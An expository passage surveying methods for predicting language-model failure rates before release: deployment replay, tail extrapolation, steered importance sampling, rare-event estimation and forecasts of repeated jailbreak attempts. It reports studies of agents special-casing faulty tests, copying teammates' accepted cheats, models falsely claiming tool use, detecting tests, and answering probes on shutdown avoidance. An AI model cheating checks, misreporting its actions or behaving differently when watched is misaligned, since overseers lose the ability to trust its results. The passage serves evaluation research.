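A developer with many users can avoid calculating probabilities by sampling from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. The developer picks random user messages from recent conversations with an existing model, keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated judge labels the replies, and the share of failures is the forecast for the failure rate after release. After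 release, the developer checks the forecast by applying the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers, users who had not allowed this use of their data, and conversations with attached files. The team forecast 20 types of failure for GPT-5.4. They fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes, and made those for earlier releases retrospectively.

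They compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first was the previous model's failure rate. The second used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The team converted failure rates on these prompts into estimates for ordinary use, based on how the two rates had been related in earlier models. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

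| Type of failure | Replay forecast | Rate after release | Previous model's rate | Estimate from Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 | – |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 | – |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 | – |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
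| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Half of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of about 1.5 of the actual rate after release. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast.

That miss shows that a bound valid for one distribution can be far too low for another. The team had about 200,000 conversations with the previous model to replay, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three failures. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound at 95 per cent confidence would be about 3.9 per 100,000, and the actual rate was nine times higher. The bound would have been correct for replayed conversations, but real ones differed from them in ways that affected the failure rate.

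Some failures were even harder to predict from hard prompts. None of the four models produced extremist content on the Challenging Prompts for that category, but all of them did in real use, at rates of up to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

Replay had mixed results against the baselines. Each forecast was scored by how probable it made the observed number of failures. On this measure, replay beat the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It beat the estimates from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirming their hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in that baseline after seeing the outcomes.

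Replay did better in categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 cases and the estimates from Challenging Prompts in 4 of 4. But selecting large changes puts the previous model's rates at a disadvantage, because using them as a forecast assumes no change and so guarantees an error of at least that factor. Comparing the predicted directions of change is fairer to both methods. In 13 cases with large changes across three releases, replay correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common 12 times, compared with 7 times for Challenging Prompts.

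The team then replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations to find out where the errors came from. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real service, such as how tools responded. If the replay system had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The change in users' conversations from one release to the next therefore mattered less than the imperfect replay. But failure rates also varied from week to week for the same model, often by more than they changed between successive models. Some of this variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt.

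OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a smaller error from the replay system itself, with a median of 1.2-fold when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay system too much for a fair comparison.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model use the live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses. They then showed a model a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When the simulator lacked these aids, the simulated run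 was chosen only 11.6 per cent of the time.

### How different the usual tests are

Williams and colleagues also measured how easily a model can tell tests from real use. They showed complete GPT-5.2 conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test.

| Source of the conversation | Share that the model took for a test |
|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% |
| Replay | 5.12% |
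| Conventional tests of alignment and ability | 98.9–100% |

These figures also give a lower limit on total variation distance. The model applied the label "test" to conventional tests at least 93.5 percentage points more often than to real conversations, so the distance between the two sets of inputs is at least 93.5 per cent. The distance bound is therefore almost useless for estimating the failure rate in ChatGPT from the rate on those tests. It would allow a model that never failed on the tests to fail on 93.5 per cent of real conversations.

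The 0.26-point gap for replay shows only that this model could not tell test inputs from those met in use, and a better detector might. When the two are similar, a model is also less likely to behave well only because it has recognised a test.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside auditors cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to share. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The team also used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often, and were right 63.9 per cent of the time.

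An outside auditor usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. For the failures that concerned misalignment rather than forbidden content, the average error was 2.5-fold when the judge saw the reasoning and 3.1-fold when the reasoning was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance.

WildChat is least useful for failures that involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same kind of replay on more models and found errors about 37 times as large for these failures as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

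This seriously limits independent audits. An auditor could use public chats to estimate how often a model produces hateful replies, but would need other data to estimate how often it lies about having finished a programming task. It is also unclear how accurate public data is for other developers' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT models and OpenAI checked it only against its own traffic.

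### New uses and users who adapt

Replaying old conversations tests a model only on situations that have already occurred. When a model can do something its predecessor could not, people will give it tasks that do not appear in those conversations. If such tasks make up 2 per cent of use, they could raise the failure rate by as much as 2 percentage points, however many old conversations the developer replays.

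*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model that could work on its own for very long periods failed during internal use in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. Limited release can thus supply inputs that no earlier conversation contains, but it reveals failures only after they have happened to someone.

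Users also adapt to the model. If they find that a rare kind of request gets harmful answers and start sending it a hundred times as often, those requests will cause a hundred times as many failures as replay predicted, even though the model has not changed.

Replay also stops after one reply, so it misses what a user would have said next. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. The 2.5-fold limit on the error for GPT-5.4 suggests that users did not change their behaviour much between these similar chat models. The team acknowledge that this is weak evidence about a model with new abilities.

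### Agents that see each other's work

The inputs can also change because other agents produce them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the fault.

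Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each member's earlier code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents whose record included an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work.

A low rate for single agents can therefore be misleading. If each of 16 agents has a 7 per cent chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that at least one of a given agent's 15 teammates cheats is about 66 per cent. If agents then cheat 94 per cent of the time when a teammate has cheated and 4 per cent of the time when none has, about 64 per cent would cheat in the second round. In Vaid's teams, however, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence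 in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents in the team chat helped more, although most agents ignored the warnings once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted.

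Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem in the same networks, so the effect depended heavily on the task.

The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see one. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra and from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that even small open-weight models that had learned to cheat could pass the habit to stronger models through code and shared memory.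 According to Vaid, that study ranked the developers' models differently, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid's results are strong evidence that seeing other agents' work can change a model's behaviour, because Vaid varied what the agents saw while keeping the model the same. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that no honest solution could pass.

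An auditor can allow for such effects by using statistical model checking and counting a run of the whole team, rather than of a single agent, as one test. The certificate would then apply to that team size, set of instructions and shared record, on the tasks the auditor sampled.

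## Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in 100 million, or about ten a day. An auditor who tests it on a million random requests has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure. The zero-failure bound would then allow a failure rate of up to three in a million, or 3,000 failures a day. To certify a rate of one in 100 million, the auditor would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

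Several methods extract information about such failures from far fewer tests. Most of them estimate the failure rate, and the estimate may be too high or too low. A sound lower bound guarantees that the rate is at least some number, so it can prove that a model is dangerous. Proving that a model is safe requires a sound upper bound, which guarantees that the rate is at most some number.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

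A refusal looks the same whether the prompt had a one in a thousand or a one in a trillion chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by researchers at Anthropic, used this chance, called the elicitation probability, to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

Suppose an auditor measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 random prompts. One prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

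| One prompt in | has an elicitation probability above | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.003% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.04% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | Forecast |

In practice, the auditor fits a line to more than two points:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
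3. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. One of its main theorems concerns the maximum of many independent values. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the number of values grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the chance that the maximum exceeds a high value x is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β) for some constants μ and β, so its logarithm is close to a straight line in x.

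The theorem does not determine which family applies. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. They suggest that trying more prompts resembles training for longer.

To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that each of four models would reply with one particular sentence that revealed key information. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest value of this probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

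Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent of all forecasts were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by over three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, and 72 per cent of its forecasts were too low.

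The same line also forecasts the chance that at least one of n prompts gets a harmful answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to get one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

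One exact sentence is a narrow definition of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted every answer that contained a key word. In three-quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50 per cent. This version needs no access to token probabilities, but sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts produces 100,000 answers to judge. Even then, 100 answers per prompt are too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero.

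They also forecast misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different system prompts. On questions where no system prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

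### When the tail is not a straight line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out these forecasts assume that the line stays straight far beyond the tested prompts and that the sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in use.

The second assumption can fail without any sign in the data. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses an obscure code that almost always gets a harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 1 per cent chance of including one, but a million prompts in deployment will include about ten. In the example above, the auditor would forecast an elicitation probability of 0.3 per cent for the worst of a million prompts, when the true value is close to 100 per cent. A better forecasting formula would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that nobody can predict a model's behaviour on rare prompts from its behaviour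 on common ones if the common ones carry little information about the rare ones.

They tested the method on real user prompts from WildChat labelled "toxic", measuring the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for the worst prompt in all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about one-sixtieth of the actual probability for the worst of another 2,050.

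This record is worse than the one Jones and colleagues found, probably because the prompts differed. They generated all the prompts for a question from a single instruction, so their small and large sets were alike. When the tail is straight, the method tends to forecast too high. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, the highest score is as rare as one in 1,780. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low, while a missing kind of prompt always lowers it.

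Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a set of training prompts into a small sample and a large one, and train the model to reduce the error of the forecast from the small sample. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. However, improving the forecast can make the model less safe. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Their main method therefore blocks updates that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

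Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how much data an auditor needs to check whether the tail is straight. A tail's shape depends on a number called the tail index, ξ. It is zero for the straight line that Jones and colleagues assume, positive for a heavier tail and negative for a tail with an upper limit.

Small differences in ξ can greatly change an extrapolation. In the example above, the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 was 0.04 per cent. If ξ were −0.3 beyond the measured prompts, the true figure would be 0.004 per cent, and if ξ were 0.3, it would be 1.8 per cent. Zhou calculates that a tester needs about 1,570 values from each tail to detect a difference of 0.1 between two tail indices. If the tail is the top 5 per cent, that requires about 31,400 prompts per model. The same formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.3 for an estimate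 from ten values, so a tester cannot tell from the ten highest scores whether the line is straight.

Zhou also shows that a small sample or a capped score can mislead a tester. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Even the larger samples gave misleading values, because the toxicity scores could not exceed 1 and many were clustered just below it. After Zhou converted the scores to a scale without an upper limit, the tail indices of four models fell from around 0.9 to 1.2 to between −0.18 and zero.

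Zhou did not test Jones and colleagues' forecasts, but the corrected tails are close to straight, which slightly favours their first assumption, at least for toxicity scores. The tails provide no evidence about kinds of prompt missing from the sample.

### Making failures more common

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by sampling from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the difference. Let T(y) be the probability that the tested model gives answer y to a certain prompt, and U(y) the probability that an altered, unsafe copy gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge labels y as harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is then the average of

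h(y) · T(y)/U(y)

over answers from the unsafe copy, provided that the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose the original model begins its answer with "Sure" 0.02 per cent of the time, and half of those answers, but no others, are harmful. Its elicitation probability is then 0.01 per cent, and 1,000 sampled answers have a 90 per cent chance of containing nothing harmful. The unsafe copy begins with "Sure" half the time and otherwise behaves like the original, so about 250 of its 1,000 answers are harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002/0.5, or 0.0004, which is the original's probability of beginning with "Sure" divided by the copy's. The estimate is therefore 250 × 0.0004/1,000, or 0.01 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 per cent of that value. Matching that precision by sampling the original directly would take over three million answers.

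Now suppose that the original also begins with "Hypothetically" 0.1 per cent of the time, always followed by a harmful answer, while the copy does so only once in a million answers. The true elicitation probability is then 0.11 per cent. But a sample of 1,000 answers from the copy has a 99.9 per cent chance of not including this opening, and the estimate then stays near 0.01 per cent and still looks precise. If the opening does appear once, that answer counts as 1,000 and the estimate jumps to about 100 per cent. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but almost every estimate is about one eleventh of the true value.

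Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the unsafe copy by activation steering. They subtract the model's average activations on harmless examples from its average activations on harmful ones, and add the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes. To keep the copy close to the original, they mix the two models' token probabilities at each step and can switch to the original after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose the steering strength, the mix and when to switch.

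They first sampled 10,000 answers from each of five unaltered models to each of 313 harmful requests, without any attempt to trick the models.

| Model | Requests where the single most likely answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
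| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of this increase may come from errors by the judge, which was also a language model. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of requests, even if the tested model never failed. To measure such low failure rates, the judge must wrongly flag answers less often than the tested model fails.

With the steered copy, Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from these 10,000 answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they estimated a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But they left out requests for which direct sampling had found no harmful answer, so the comparison does not check the smallest estimates. One of these was five in a trillion, for a request to Phi-4 about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When another language model reworded that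 request in 25 ways, the highest estimate was 0.15 per cent. An estimate for one wording therefore does not cover the other wordings that users will send.

Mixing in the original model ensures that the copy can give any answer the original can, but some of those answers can still be very unlikely. If the mix is half and half, an answer could lose up to half its probability at each token, making it about a million times rarer after 20 tokens. The copy could then miss it, just as it could miss the answers that begin with "Hypothetically".

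### Estimating failures without finding any

Importance sampling can count only the failures it finds. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) looks for methods without this limitation. It gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives an easy estimate of that code's probability, one in 2²⁵⁶.

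One method for estimating the rate of such failures uses the network's activations. Suppose a network fails only when two internal quantities are both high, and each is high on one input in 1,000. If the quantities are independent, the network fails on one input in a million. An auditor who runs 1,000 inputs will see each quantity high about once, but almost certainly not on the same input. By combining every observed value of the first quantity with every observed value of the second, the auditor gets a million artificial cases, of which about one is a failure.

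Wu and Hilton's method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations just before the network's final step into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them in this way. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In the example, the network would fail on one input in 1,000 if the two quantities were always high on the same inputs, and it would never fail if they were never high together.

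They tested their methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top-ranked output on inputs of random tokens. They measured the true rates, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, using 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input. Each method had a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs. Two forms of importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the token, did best, followed by QLD. Fitting a normal curve, much as RoMA does, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

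Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a problem with this ranking. Wu and Hilton's score was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not know. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

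Parulekar and Liu propose another method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a population of activations from ordinary inputs and rank them by how close they bring the network to producing the token.
2. Keep those above a threshold and record what share they make up.
3. Copy the survivors and move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold.
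4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the network produces the token, then multiply the recorded shares.

If a tenth of the population survives each round, six rounds are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

The best method depended on the penalties for overestimates and underestimates. When the penalties were roughly equal, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much heavier, QLD beat the new method because QLD tended to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures might therefore prefer QLD, but its estimates are not guaranteed upper bounds.

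The new method moves activations according to a distribution fitted to ordinary inputs, and some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu say that it estimates risk and does not certify safety. Even the "true" rates are uncertain for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion runs would contain only about four instances of a one-in-a-billion event. All these results are for single tokens from tiny networks, and it is unclear how well the methods would work for long harmful answers from a large model.

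### Proving that a prompt is dangerous

Nazeri and colleagues search a tree of possible answers to a prompt, in which each branch adds a token. They add up exact probabilities, so their lower bound holds with certainty.

Suppose an answer begins with "Sure" with probability 0.01, and a forbidden word then follows with probability 0.02. Answers that begin with this pair of words have a combined probability of 0.0002. If the judge labels this beginning as harmful, the prompt's elicitation probability is at least 0.0002, whatever the rest of the tree contains. Each further harmful branch adds to this lower bound.

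This requires a judge that counts an answer as harmful whenever its beginning is harmful. A list of forbidden words meets this condition, but a judge that would excuse a harmful opening because the model later corrects itself does not.

Nazeri and colleagues decide where to search by comparing the activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, much as in activation steering. They first explore the branches that are both likely and similar to the harmful answers. If the comparison is misleading, the bound is weaker but still valid. In one experiment, the search found a low-probability token that was consistently among the model's ten most likely tokens and led to harmful answers whenever the model sampled it.

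The table gives some of the results at a temperature of 1.0, with each token sampled from the model's ten most likely. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens. Direct sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower bound was zero in every case.

| Request | Model | Lower bound from the search | 95% upper bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2% |
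| Ingredients of the same explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 26.4% |
| Software for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2% |
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.2% |

In the first row, the upper bound is more than 100,000 times the lower bound. The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens make up at most a few dozen answers. More sampling would lower them only in proportion to the number of answers. A small lower bound can still matter for a popular prompt. If users sent the first request a million times a day, the model would give an average of at least 0.4 answers a day that that judge would label harmful.

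In principle, the auditor could also use the same tree to get an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of all the complete harmless answers found so far and subtracting the total from 1. But to prove that the elicitation probability is below one in a million, those answers would have to cover more than 99.9999 per cent of the probability. If each token had just two equally likely options, there would be about 10³⁰ answers of 100 tokens, and the search would have to check nearly all of them. The search for harmful answers avoids this problem because a few branches can be enough to prove danger.

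### Why upper bounds stop near 1/n

Suppose a model fails on a share 1/n of inputs and its other answers contain no evidence of this. It has about a 37 per cent chance of passing every one of n random tests, so passing them all cannot certify a failure rate below 1/n with a 5 per cent chance of error.

Measuring elicitation probabilities exactly does not remove the problem. If 1,000 random prompts all have elicitation probabilities below one in a million, up to about 0.3 per cent of all prompts could still always get a harmful answer. The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent, the same as after 1,000 ordinary tests with no failures.

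| Method | Access it needs | Result | Where failures could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Answers only | Upper bound of about 3/n; a certificate of safety at that rate | Among the untested inputs, up to the bound |
| Tail extrapolation | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Estimate; no certificate | In a kind of prompt that the sample lacks, or a tail that bends upwards |
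| Importance sampling with a steered copy | Weights | Estimate for one prompt; no certificate | In answers that the copy rarely gives |
| Activation-based estimation | Activations and the weights of the final step | Estimate; no certificate | In dependencies that the fitted distribution leaves out |
| Partial search of the answer tree | Token probabilities, and activations to guide the search | Lower bound for one prompt; a certificate of danger | In the unexplored branches |

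The weights determine every answer, so access to them could in principle settle the question. But these methods use that access to guide a search or fit a distribution, and neither accounts for everything the model might do. An auditor can get an upper bound below 1/n from them only by adding an assumption, such as a straight tail or a limit on how much rarer any harmful answer can be in the steered copy than in the original.

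Tests can support such an assumption only over the range they cover. Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts for 90,000 prompts because they had measured that many. Checking a forecast for a billion prompts in the same way would take about a billion measurements, which would make the forecast unnecessary.

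## Inputs chosen by an adversary

Suppose a model fails on only one prompt, which makes up one in a million of its requests and always gets a harmful answer. Someone who sends 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the failure, but an adversary who has found the prompt can cause it every time and share the prompt with others.

The failure rate p is an average of elicitation probabilities, but an attacker cares about the highest one. If p is at most 0.1 per cent, prompts that fail more than half the time make up less than 0.2 per cent of the test distribution. But this bound limits the elicitation probability of a single prompt only if that prompt is common. A prompt that makes up 1 per cent of the test distribution can fail at most 10 per cent of the time, while one that makes up less than 0.1 per cent could fail every time.

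We can also model the attacker as a distribution of use concentrated on one prompt. In the example, that prompt is a million times as likely in use as in testing. To certify a failure rate of at most 1 per cent under this distribution, an auditor would need about 300 million random tests without a failure.

The attacker needs far fewer prompts if the search is not random. If one prompt in a million is bad, random guessing takes about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If every reply ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 replies would be enough. An auditor cannot tell from the failure rate which figure is closer to the number of prompts the attacker would need.

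### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also send the same prompt many times. If the prompt's elicitation probability is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With an elicitation probability of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 9.5 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. To keep that chance below 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the elicitation probability must be below about one in 100,000. Certifying this for a single prompt takes about 299,000 clean answers, or 299 unsuccessful campaigns of 1,000 attempts each.

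An attacker can usually vary the wording of a harmful request, and some requests are much easier to get answered than others. These differences affect how fast the risk grows. The table shows three sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 1 per cent per attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | Requests answered within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 63% | over 99.9% |
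| 1.99% for half of the requests, 0.01% for the rest | 44% | 55% |
| 100% for one request in 100, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% |

An auditor who has made only one attempt at each request cannot tell these cases apart. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result of many attempts from a smaller number. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that the model still resists then shrinks as a power of the number of attempts. After n attempts at each request, the auditor estimates the exponent c from the numbers of successes and calculates

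share resisted after N attempts ≈ share resisted after n attempts × (n/N)^c.

For example, if c is 0.4 and the model still resists 30 per cent of requests after 100 attempts at each, it should resist about 12 per cent after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of attack technique, target model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests answered within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. When they instead applied the formula for a single prompt to each request's observed success rate, the average error was 12.04 points, and the predictions were too low in 11 combinations and exact in the twelfth.

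The predictions were too low because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated success rate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. A request with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent has a 61 per cent chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but a 99 per cent chance of at least one in 1,000.

Single-attempt results can also put risks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack technique was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

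The method produces a forecast rather than a certificate. The forecast was accurate up to ten times the number of attempts measured, but nobody has checked it against a campaign of a million attempts. The beta distribution it uses implies that every request will eventually succeed, so the method cannot show that a model will always refuse a given request. The results also depend on which judge scores the responses. For one technique used against Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored 97.6 per cent of requests as answered and another scored 88.0 per cent.

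### What a failed search proves

Red teaming is a search for inputs that make a model fail. A failure that a reviewer confirms disproves the claim that the model never fails, but finding none may mean either that the model is safe or that the search was poor.

Kaur shows that the value of a failed search depends on two rates. Let q1 be the probability that the search succeeds against an unsafe model, and q0 the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

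(1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

The table shows two searches that are equally good at breaking unsafe models. In both cases, the auditor initially considers the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable.

| q1 | q0 | Chance that the model is unsafe after one failed search | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 12% |

When q0 is 10 per cent, one failed search divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. An auditor would need about 4,400 random prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. When q0 is 85 per cent, five failed searches divide the odds by only 7.6, because such a search breaks nearly every model and its failure is most likely bad luck. A reader therefore needs a red team's success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones.

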